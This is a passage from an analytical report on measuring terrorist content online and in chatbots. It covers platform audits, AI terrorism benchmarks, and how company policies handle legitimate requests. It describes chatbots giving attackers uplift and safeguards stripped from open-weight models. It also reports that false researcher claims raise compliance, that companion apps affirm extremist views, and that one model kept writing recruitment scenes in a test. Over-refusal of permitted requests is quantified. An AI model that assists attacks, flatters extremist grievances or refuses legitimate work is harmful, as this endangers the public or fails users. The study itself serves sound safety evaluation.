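CEP concluded from these results that YouTube was probably not using hashes properly, because 91 percent of the uploads were of videos uploaded more than once. Users uploaded one film, which called for attacks in Western countries, at least 12 times. Scientific American noted CEP's concerns but reported that YouTube had made progress. YouTube's removal of three-quarters of the uploads within two hours supports that view.

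The test could not show what share of attempted uploads YouTube stopped, because videos blocked before publication never appeared in CEP's searches. The 1,348 copies that CEP found would look like a minor failure if YouTube had blocked 50,000 others, but a serious one if it had blocked none. The software also missed any video with an innocuous title and description, and CEP followed each upload for only three days, so the true number of views was higher.

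CEP also had an interest in the result, because one of its advisers had developed the hashing tool used in the test and CEP wanted platforms to use hashing more. This is a reason to treat CEP's explanation of the counts with caution, though it does not invalidate the counts themselves. The most useful finding needs little explanation. YouTube left 60 percent of the 278 accounts open after removing their videos, which a proactive rate would not have shown.

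### Auditing procedures in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), each company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to relevant data and premises.

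The auditors examine whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risk that its service spreads illegal content, handling complaints about removals, and reporting suspected crimes that threaten life. The audits therefore cover some user protections that EY's assessment of Meta left out.

The accounting firm KPMG, itself one of the auditors, compared 23 audits in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion, but only 6 percent of the opinions on individual duties were negative. X received a negative overall opinion despite having no negative opinions on individual duties, because the European Commission had so many open investigations into the company.

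The findings on individual duties are more informative. In 43 percent of cases, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether companies promptly told people who reported illegal content what they had decided and how to challenge it. For decisions on complaints, the figure was 24 percent. Auditors also found keyword lists too short to detect threats to life reliably, and significant delays in passing such threats on.

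Some companies had also failed to publish the accuracy figures that the Act requires for automated moderation in each official EU language. These figures could reveal errors that a worldwide average hides. But Arabic is not an official EU language, so even full compliance would not show how often platforms wrongly remove Arabic posts.

#### Who sets the standard

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. On the duty to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process. The law set no clear benchmark for a good assessment, which left companies largely free to define their own. An industry group advised auditors not to reach conclusions on many matters that the Commission was already investigating, so auditors gave no verdict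 on some of the most disputed duties.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions on such matters, some of them negative. For example, it found that X had not properly assessed how its content moderation and recommendation systems affected risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and withheld its opinion. Companies may change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it, but FTI's experience could make firms that hope to be rehired more reluctant to reach negative conclusions.

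At least outsiders could follow the dispute, because companies must publish both the audit and their response. GIFCT, by contrast, has not listed the recommendations from START's review of its database.

Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram in 2025 because of the European Commission's investigations. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users simple ways to report illegal content or effective ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

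Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that the latest company assessments and outside audits do not address whether firms are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, disclosed that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the service. Like a count of removals, the number is hard to interpret without an estimate of what the company missed.

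### Compulsory questions in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can require companies to answer specific questions and penalise those that do not. In March 2024 it asked Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X about terrorist and violent extremist content. The questions covered the 11 months to the end of February 2024. The regulator is a public body, so the companies did not choose or pay it.

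X challenged its notice before a tribunal. Telegram answered five months late and received a penalty of A$957,780, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Responses to transparency notices*. Telegram did not pay and argued in court that it was not the provider of the Telegram service, but it dropped the case in November 2025.

The answers revealed gaps that companies had little reason to make public. The eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025) records that WhatsApp did not detect live-streamed terrorist content at all, and that Meta had no measures to detect it in Messenger Rooms, its group video service. This was almost five years after the Christchurch attack. A company can have a high proactive rate despite such gaps, because it does not find violations in the places it does not check.

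#### Google's answers about Gemini

The regulator also asked Google about Gemini, its AI model. Google compared pictures that users uploaded to Gemini with known images of child sexual abuse. It did not compare them with known terrorist images, although YouTube and Drive, its file-storage service, already used hashes from GIFCT's database. Instead, a classifier checked uploaded pictures for violations of Google's rules, including its rules on terrorist content. Other classifiers checked Gemini's answers and blocked unsafe ones before users saw them.

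Hash matching cannot recognise a picture that Gemini has just generated, so not using it there left a smaller gap than it would on YouTube.

In March 2025 the eSafety Commissioner published the best-known number from Google's answers, 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini, and a news story by Kaye repeated it. Four months later, the Commissioner's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) corrected this account, explaining that Google had reviewed the reports under its rules on "Dangerous Content", which cover more than terrorism. The number that concerned terrorist material is therefore unknown. Google also could not confirm how many of the reports were justified.

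Even a verified figure would be a poor measure of misuse. Strangers can see a public post and report it, but usually only the person who made a request sees a chatbot's answer, and someone who wanted propaganda has no reason to report it. An AI company's proactive rate, the share of violations it acted on that it found before a user reported them, would therefore probably be close to 100 percent however many harmful answers its filters missed.

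Google's corrections also show a weakness of written questions. The regulator could compel an answer but depended on the company to make it complete. Almost a year after its original response, Google told the regulator about another tool, which could match parts of known terrorist videos shared through Drive.

### Audit duties on AI developers

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of large AI developers every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It resembles laws in California and New York that require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks. Audits against such a plan would probably cover the risk that a model might help terrorists make a weapon capable of mass killing. They would be less likely to cover recruitment posters or wrongly refused questions from history students, unless the developer's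 plan included them.

Another set of audits could begin much sooner. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, but the accord is not legally binding.

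The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for standards on internal controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), so they may choose their auditors before the standards exist. The first auditors under the Digital Services Act had a similar problem, and many of them ended up checking paperwork.

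Monitoring a model's safety could include testing whether it helps people plan attacks. But there appears to be no specific commitment to examine terrorism-related answers, or to count the legitimate requests a model refuses and the accounts a company wrongly closes.

The Digital Services Act may come closer to covering both kinds of error. Its duties for the largest services will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, and Peers lists the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights among the risks these services must assess. An auditor could therefore ask OpenAI about both terrorist material and restrictions on lawful speech.

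ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that it is still unclear whether the DSA's duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the European Commission disagrees, an audit might cover how ChatGPT handles a search for a terrorist manifesto but not how it handles a request to write one.

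Wrongful blocks would be easier to measure than dangerous answers that get through. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and its filters block 2,000 requests. Auditors who read a random sample of 400 blocked requests could estimate the share of wrongful blocks to within about five percentage points. But if the model gives dangerous help in 100 of the million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain, on average, only one of them. Auditors would need to concentrate on conversations that already looked suspicious, or send the model test requests, as outside researchers do.

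Both samples would require auditors to read private conversations, so the company would need strict rules on access and on removing personal details. A sample of blocked requests would miss refusals the model learned in training, because no filter records them. To measure those refusals, auditors would have to search ordinary conversations or rely on the refusal rates companies publish from their own tests.

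## Tests of whether AI models assist terrorists

Outsiders can rarely read users' private conversations with an AI company's chatbot, but they can send it their own requests and grade the answers. Several organisations did so in 2026. Some posed as attackers seeking practical help, and others posed as people with a grievance to see whether the chatbot would agree with them.

These tests partly filled a gap in existing testing. GNET writes that AI companies focus on chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, and models that seek power or deceive people, and give too little weight to terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that American agreements with developers on testing before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Those categories don't include planning a stabbing.

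### How the July pilot measured uplift

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit run by Adam Hadley, had warned in 2023 about AI-made variants of propaganda. In July 2026 it published a pilot benchmark, a standard set of requests for comparing models. The group's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports almost 2,500 graded answers from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight (downloadable) and four were closed (available only through a company's service).

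The organisation drew up a list of about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Every request was a single question in English with no follow-up. The testers did not try to trick the models or repeat a request after a refusal.

They graded answers by uplift, the help a model gives beyond what its user could readily find elsewhere. To estimate it, they ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and compared the model's answer with that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also considered whether the answer was accurate, because a confident but wrong answer gives an attacker no uplift.

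The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. For another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. About a third of all answers (32 percent, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave uplift, meaning help that would be useful to an attacker. If none of the full refusals gave uplift, roughly three in four of the remaining answers did.

On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

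Two of the open-weight models were versions whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. They raised the overall figure only slightly. Even if every answer in which those two complied gave uplift, the other 25 models would still have given uplift about 27 percent of the time, assuming every model received the same number of requests.

The average counts a little-used model as heavily as ChatGPT, so it does not show how likely a typical user is to get dangerous help. The ranking is also approximate. Each model gave about 92 answers, so chance alone could move the result of a model that complied half the time by around ten percentage points either way. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, came out safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped versions and two models from the French company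 Mistral came last. The gap between the top and the bottom is unlikely to be chance, but the order of the top three might be.

Uplift is a better measure than a refusal rate because it separates useful answers from useless ones. However, it compares only the text of the model's answer with the text of search results, so it does not show whether a person could do more with the answer. Testing that would require an experiment in which some people had the model and others had only a search engine. The result also depends on how skilled the imagined searcher is, because an answer may offer a great deal to a teenager even if it offers nothing new to a chemist.

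Hadley argues that critics who say the information is already online consider only the risk of a single decisive disclosure. Over a long exchange, a model could also correct small mistakes, settle doubts and encourage someone to continue. This is plausible, but the pilot could not test it because each exchange ended after one answer.

He describes every figure in the pilot as a lower bound. That is reasonable insofar as a user who repeats a failed request will sometimes succeed. But the 26 uses tested might have been easier or harder for the models to refuse than the other 125 or so, so results for the whole list could be higher or lower.

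Tech Against Terrorism paid for the pilot itself, but it offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their testing, so it has an interest in showing that they need this help. The Counter Extremism Project similarly had an interest in hashing when it tested YouTube.

### Why some topics had weaker safeguards

The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding discovery (operational security) and about using AI agents to plan or run operations.

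Hadley concludes that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. Terrorists can obviously be expected to ask about bombs, so the examples that teach a model to refuse probably include many such questions. If so, developers could close much of the gap by training on a wider range of requests.

But some of these topics are harder to refuse without turning away ordinary users. People ask about knives because they cook or camp, and advice on keeping messages private is as useful to a journalist as to a terrorist. A model that refused 80 percent of questions about privacy would be nearly useless on that subject.

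This explanation does not cover improvised chemical weapons, which have few innocent uses. Nor does it excuse answering people who had just said they wanted to cause harm. Breaking the results down by both topic and stated purpose would help separate the two explanations. If models refused privacy questions from declared attackers but answered them for everyone else, the low refusal rate would partly reflect good judgement.

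The pilot covered 26 topics and collected about 92 answers per model, an average of three or four per topic. It can therefore show that models as a group are weak on a topic, but it offers little evidence about whether any one model is.

### What a claim to be a researcher should change

With each request, the testers said they wanted to cause harm, had no particular purpose, or were doing research. They kept the technical content the same. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the testers said they wanted to cause harm and 42 percent when they said they were researchers.

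Hadley sees this as a structural weakness, because a would-be attacker can falsely claim to be doing research. Developers train models both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and these aims conflict when a user makes such a claim. In the pilot, the model received only one message and could not check the claim.

Claiming to be a researcher may matter less than the two numbers suggest. DW compares the 42 percent with the overall figure of 32 percent. If both figures use the same measure and each purpose accompanied a third of the requests, models must have complied about 37 percent of the time when users neither stated a harmful purpose nor claimed to be researchers. Only about five points of the difference would then come from the research claim. Most of it would come from attackers who stated a harmful purpose, so a real attacker could gain most of the benefit by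 not mentioning one.

The gap is also not a fault in itself, since a model that complied with 42 percent of requests from both researchers and declared attackers would have no gap and would be more dangerous. When a request can serve good or bad ends, a model should respond differently to someone who says they intend to kill people. It should refuse to give either group instructions that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and for those even 17 percent compliance is far too high.

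What rate would be right for real researchers depends on the request. Let *q* be the share of people who make a certain request, and claim to be researchers, but intend harm. Let *B* be the benefit of answering a genuine researcher and *H* the expected harm of answering an attacker. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*.

If 1 in 10,000 of these people is an attacker, the model should answer as long as the expected harm from answering the attacker is less than 9,999 times the benefit to each honest person. A question about how an armed group raises money would probably meet this condition, but a request for a working recipe for a weapon that could kill hundreds would not.

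Uplift affects both sides of this calculation. If a web search gives the same information, the model's answer helps neither an attacker nor a researcher much. The value of *q* can also change, because more attackers will make a claim once they learn that it works. The more generously a model treats the claim, the weaker it becomes as evidence.

The right compliance rate is therefore close to zero for some requests and close to 100 percent for others. An average of 42 percent could come from a model that answers the safer requests and refuses the worst, or from one that does the opposite. The pilot treats every request as harmful and every compliant answer as assistance to terrorism, so by its own standard the right rate is zero for everyone. Measuring how often models refuse legitimate requests, such as researchers' ordinary questions, would require a separate test.

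A company could also ask for evidence that is harder to fake. It might give wider access to verified staff at a university or counter-terrorism organisation, and give little weight to unsupported claims. This would help established institutions much more than students or freelance journalists, for the same reason that YouTube's appeals worked best for groups with connections.

### What it took to fail in October

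In its next round, Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). This October figure is the share of models that fell below a pass mark. In July, the organisation reported the share of answers that gave uplift, so the two figures do not show that models had become worse.

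A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model could therefore score 97 and still fail. This standard is defensible because one set of working instructions could be enough for an attack, even if the model refused every other request.

But the chance of failing also depends on how many questions the testers ask. If a model gives a complete answer to a share *p* of mass-casualty requests, and its answers are independent, its chance of failing after *n* requests is

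1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a model assists with an average of one in 200 terrorist requests, and a single failure means failing the test. It would have about a 22 percent chance of failing a test with 50 of these requests and a 63 percent chance with 200. Longer tests find rare failures more reliably, so two pass rates are comparable only if the tests contain similar numbers of these requests.

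The three in five that failed also include versions with their safeguards removed. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and developers cannot recall the copies. Every version altered this way failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 without its safeguards. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the altered version answered them in detail.

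Neither The Express Tribune nor Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports how many of the tested models had their safeguards removed. Without that number, the failure rate for models with their safeguards in place could be almost anything from zero to 60 percent, assuming exactly 130 models took part and 78 failed.

| Stripped versions in the test | Failures among the other models | Failure rate among the others |
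|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 of 120 | 57% |
| 30 | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| 50 | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| 70 | 8 of 60 | 13% |

Including stripped versions helps describe what an attacker can obtain, but it makes the failure rate less suitable as a grade for the industry. Adding ten more stripped copies of one model would raise the rate even if no developer had done anything differently.

Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal use. The original model's score of 97 supports the claim about evaluation. The policies offer little protection once somebody runs a stripped copy on their own computer, where Meta can't see what they ask or close an account.

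The organisation also counted more than 29,000 pages on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, that advertised models without censorship or safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism called for limits on distributing modified models, independent benchmarks, and stronger protection against removing safeguards. Hugging Face said it regularly moderates content that breaks its policies, and warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. The count shows that such models are easy to find, but many of the pages could offer versions of the same few models, just as one film can have many hashes in GIFCT's database.

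Apart from one extremist chatbot, the research found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested. Individuals have used AI in real attacks, and Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI gave operational help. The October test therefore measures what attackers could get, which may be far more than they have used so far. Hadley largely agrees with the researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. He argues that a stripped model fits that description very well.

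### Help, encouragement and agreement

A model can refuse every request for instructions and still tell an angry user that his enemies deserve to be harmed. Other tests in 2026 checked for such replies, either alongside practical help or instead of it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots. They posed as two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and asked for help planning violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave assistance in the test, which collected more than 700 answers. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually every exchange. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, that would be about one in ten of Character.AI's.

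These failures are harder to excuse because the testers posed as 13-year-olds, few of whom would have a professional reason to ask. But the "eight of the ten" includes chatbots that nearly always helped and others that may have helped much less often. Violent attacks also include more than terrorism, since a pupil planning to attack a school may have no ideological motive.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) focused more on how chatbots respond to extremist beliefs. With a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten systems on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, the invented user was either curious, already committed to extremist beliefs, or looking to act on them. Two analysts each held a ten-exchange conversation for every combination of system, subject and user,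 producing 180 conversations and 1,800 answers. They labelled how the chatbot responded and scored each answer from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

Arya, a chatbot from the far-right-friendly social network Gab, skews the totals. It gave 162 high-risk answers out of 180 and produced about five in six of all the answers that actively encouraged or escalated extremist views. About 1 in 30 answers from the other nine systems was high-risk, and these more often supported a conspiracy theory than directly incited violence.

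Three of the nine were companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner. They tended to go along with what the user said, although the differences within each group were large.

| System | Answers that mainly affirmed the user's view without challenge |
|---|---|
| Nomi (companion) | 48.9% |
| Replika (companion) | 42.5% |
| Gemini | 23.9% |
| Character.ai (companion) | 20.6% |
| Llama through Meta AI | 19.4% |
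| ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok | 3.3–7.2% |

The researchers had configured the companions to be loyal, "edgy" and non-judgemental friends, which may explain some of this agreement. But users can choose similar personalities, so a safeguard that fails when they do offers little protection.

Average risk among the nine systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards could weaken as a conversation goes on. But later questions may simply have been harder, because analysts followed a loose script and wrote their own questions when they noticed a weakness. Sending the same final question with and without the preceding conversation would separate the two effects.

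None of these tests measured persuasion. The invented users had no beliefs to change, so the researchers could only judge whether an answer looked likely to strengthen extremist views. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations with real-world action. An answer that agrees with a grievance might draw someone further into extremism, or keep them talking long enough to hear an objection.

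The results for Meta's systems depend heavily on what each test counts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in Tech Against Terrorism's test. Meta AI almost always helped the fictional teenagers in CCDH's test. In ISD's conversations, Llama, accessed through Meta AI, never actively encouraged or escalated extremist views, but it affirmed them without challenge in about a fifth of its answers.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The first test used a model that people can download, while the other two used Meta's consumer assistant, which may run a different model with its own instructions and filters. The tests also differed in who was asking and what counted as failure. An audit at McGill University compared consumer products with the access that companies sell to developers, which can show how much depends on the product built around a model. Claude's results are easier to interpret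 because it did well under more than one definition of failure. It was among the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot and the only one that consistently calmed conversations in ISD's study.

### When judges disagree about an answer

Platforms have argued for years about when discussion of a violent group becomes praise, and the people who grade chatbots now argue about the same question.

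In ISD's study, both analysts scored every answer and then discussed their differences, with a senior expert if necessary. They still disagreed in fewer than 100 of the 1,800 cases, and for those the researchers averaged the two scores. That count leaves out disagreements resolved through discussion, so the analysts may have disagreed much more often at first.

All the unresolved cases had scores between 1 and 3. The analysts could not settle whether these answers were neutral, engaged mildly with an extremist idea or partly supported it. They had no such trouble with answers that encouraged violence. ISD's scale gives a 3, moderate risk, to an answer that neither endorses nor clearly challenges a harmful belief. A chatbot's answer could therefore be rated a moderate risk for neutral discussion that Meta would accept in a Facebook post.

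Sympathy is similarly hard to judge. Nearly a quarter of all answers acknowledged the user's feelings, and ChatGPT did so in 43 percent of its answers even though it usually challenged the harmful belief. One judge may see this as the only way to keep an angry person listening, while another may think it tells him he is right to be angry. ISD recorded sympathy as a secondary feature, so an answer did not count as a failure just for being kind. But 62 of the answers whose main purpose was to intervene also affirmed part of the user's view without challenge, so the main label alone left out important information.

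*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes the Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which covers 11 chatbots. Researchers write messages that someone vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and a panel of experts checks that they are realistic. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot. Judges score the whole conversation against written criteria, and a majority vote settles any disagreement between them.

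Scoring the whole conversation lets judges credit a chatbot that begins sympathetically and later challenges the user. It also gives them more to disagree about. If the first eight answers are excellent and the ninth agrees that violence is understandable, judges must decide how much the ninth should count.

Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If each of three judges makes an independent mistake 10 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Voting works much less well when judges understand the criteria differently. Suppose 60 percent of qualified judges would call a conversation unsafe and 40 percent would call it safe. About 65 percent of three-person panels would fail the chatbot and 35 percent would pass it, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. A larger panel would give a more stable answer, but only because it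 would more reliably reflect the majority's definition of unsafe.

Judges who agree can also be wrong. If they share the same incomplete criteria, they can make the same mistake, as the Facebook moderators who removed the post about Abdullah Öcalan did, and the benchmark would record it as a clear result.

How much a disputed answer matters depends on how a test combines its scores. ISD averages them, so changing one answer from 2 to 3 barely affects a system's result. Under Tech Against Terrorism's October rule, a model with a score of 97 fails if a single answer is "complete" and "specific" and concerns a mass-casualty subject, and otherwise passes. Publishing the judges' individual votes on such answers would let outsiders distinguish a model that clearly failed from one that failed because two of three judges read the rule strictly.

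## AI models' refusal of legitimate requests about terrorism

A model that refused every question about terrorism would get a perfect score on Tech Against Terrorism's tests, but it could not help a reporter asking how al-Shabaab raises money or an investigator translating a witness's account of an execution. Whether such a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on what the developer's rules allow.

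### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using its products to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", or to give material support to people and organisations associated with them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The part on extremism contains no exception for journalism, education or research, although the policy mentions journalism in its rules on surveillance and fiction in its rules on impersonation. Explaining how a group recruits does not promote or facilitate terrorism, so it should not need an exception. But if the model refuses a reporter's request for such an explanation, the reporter cannot cite a sentence in the policy that explicitly allows it.

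OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" among the banned uses. The detail is in the company's *Model Spec* (2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not create content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence, but it may discuss them critically or factually, for example in news reporting, historical analysis or education.

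In OpenAI's worked examples, a model should answer a question about Islamic State but refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join, even with a disclaimer. It may quote a propaganda leaflet that calls an ethnic group parasites if it labels the quotation as propaganda and explains why the language is harmful. Meta similarly expects users who mention a listed group to make their purpose clear, but in OpenAI's example the model has to supply the context.

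Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" and has the broadest exceptions. Google may allow banned material for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The policy does not mention journalism, although Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the exceptions cover certain journalistic and academic uses. These exceptions are at Google's discretion, whereas the EU's Regulation on terrorist content exempts journalism and research by law, and a user can go to court over it.

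None of these documents contains a list like Meta's of banned groups. The companies therefore avoid publishing the oddities of an American sanctions list as their own rules. However, a Kurdish user can't look up whether a model will treat the PKK as a terrorist group or as a party to a conflict.

### Four requests under these rules

The table applies each company's rules to particular requests, because that is the easiest way to compare the rules. It gives the most natural reading of them, but a company's models may not always follow its rules.

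| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a survivor's testimony | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarise an attacker's manifesto for a court | Allowed as legal research or analysis | Probably allowed if the user supplies the text | Probably allowed as documentary use |
| Write a recruiter's lines for a novel | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly allowed as art |
| Write a recruitment post | Banned | Banned | Banned |

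#### The testimony

A survivor's account of torture by Islamic State will contain graphic detail and perhaps the captors' threats and slogans. OpenAI tells its models to translate, paraphrase or summarise sensitive text that a user supplies, even where they would not be allowed to write such text themselves. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so the extra risk is minimal. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* tell Gemini to avoid describing "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence" but also take documentary purposes into account.

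Refusing this request would be a mistake, but softening the violence in the translation would be worse, because an investigator who can't read the original might rely on the translation without noticing the change.

#### The manifesto

OpenAI's exception for supplied text covers only what the user includes in the request. If a lawyer gives only a manifesto's title or a link to it, the model is not allowed to use that to retrieve banned content. It is also not allowed to fill in missing parts of the text or correct instructions for an attack. The rule on extremism does not mention this exception, so it is unclear whether a manifesto qualifies, but the reasoning that working with supplied text adds minimal risk applies equally to manifestos.

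Whether a request is allowed can also depend on who is asking, for reasons unrelated to extremism. OpenAI requires its own approval for law enforcement uses, so a police officer may need permission for a summary that a defence lawyer can request without it. Anthropic bans using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal cases, but allows courts and law enforcement agencies to use them for legal research and analysis. Under those rules, a court could use a model to summarise the attacker's stated motives but not to recommend a sentence.

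#### The novel

A novel about radicalisation needs a recruiter whom readers can believe someone would follow. If the recruiter's speech is persuasive, somebody could copy it out of the book and use it as propaganda. OpenAI allows critical, discouraging or factual discussion of extremism. A persuasive speech is none of these by itself, though the chapter around it may be critical. OpenAI's rule on gore has an explicit exception for artistic contexts, but its rule on extremism does not.

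One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 shows how hard such a request is to judge. A simulated user asked for extremist material in the form of creative writing. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model noticed the requests were escalating and said so, but kept writing scenes that conveyed how recruitment works emotionally. It tried to balance them with criticism and disclaimers inside the story.

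Anthropic counts this as a weakness, which is fair for a test whose user is trying to draw out harmful material. But a real novelist might have sent the same messages and been pleased with the scenes. The model receives only the messages, so training it to stop in the test will also make it stop for some novelists. A sensible compromise would be to write the scene, with the listener's doubts and the consequences, but not a long speech that could stand alone, though some novelists would still find that too little.

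#### The recruitment post

All three companies ban the last request, though people with good reasons might make it, such as a researcher who wants a few hundred invented posts to train a classifier. OpenAI's general rule for sensitive content is that a model should not write new banned material, even for research that seems legitimate. Google's scientific exception might cover the researcher, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners.

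If the rules ban a researcher's request, refusing it does not count as over-refusal. A low error rate may therefore mean only that the rules are strict, as with Meta's old ban on "shaheed".

In OpenAI's model answer to the request for a pamphlet, the assistant declines to write one but outlines how such pamphlets work, what warning signs to look for and how communities can respond. That may be all a teacher needs to prepare a lesson, but it would not help the researcher.

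### How Anthropic tests for both kinds of error

AI developers publish safety reports, known as system cards, on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports two tests. One consists of requests that are harmful or clearly break the company's policy, and the other of requests on sensitive subjects that the model should answer. Both cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

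Anthropic runs the tests on the model alone, as developers can buy it, and on claude.ai, its consumer site, where the model has standing instructions on how to behave.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, bare model | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Permitted requests refused, bare model | Permitted requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
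| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

"Handled safely" means the answer did not facilitate the harm, so the term covers redirecting the user as well as refusing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version in November.

The standing instructions act somewhat like a lower threshold on a classifier. For Fable 5.1, they cut the number of unsafe answers from about 53 to 5 per 1,000 harmful requests and raise the number of wrong refusals from none to about 3 per 1,000 permitted ones. Permitted requests are far more common than harmful ones in real use. If there were 1,000 of them for every harmful one, and the test rates held, the instructions would cause about 70 wrong refusals for each unsafe answer they prevented. That would be worth it to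 prevent an answer with usable instructions for a mass killing, but probably not to prevent a few lines of mild propaganda.

More refusals do not always make a model safer. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many permitted requests as Fable 5.1 and still gave more unsafe answers.

#### What the averages hide about extremism and Arabic

Anthropic gives separate results for some subjects, such as child safety and suicide, but no separate pair of rates for extremism. It also combines the results for the seven languages. The lack of separate figures makes little difference for the bare Fable 5.1, because its average refusal rate is zero, so the rate can't be high in any language or subject.

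The overall rate of 0.34 percent on claude.ai could include much higher refusal rates for some subjects and languages. If each policy area supplied an equal share of the test, the refusal rate for permitted questions about extremism could be as high as about 5 percent. If the languages also had equal shares and all of those refusals were in Arabic, the model would have refused about a third of the Arabic questions about extremism. These are upper limits, and the real figures are probably far lower, but Meta's record in Arabic is a good reason to publish them. The test also omits Hebrew, Kurdish, Turkish, Urdu and Somali, which many people use to write about armed groups.

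#### Who writes and grades the tests

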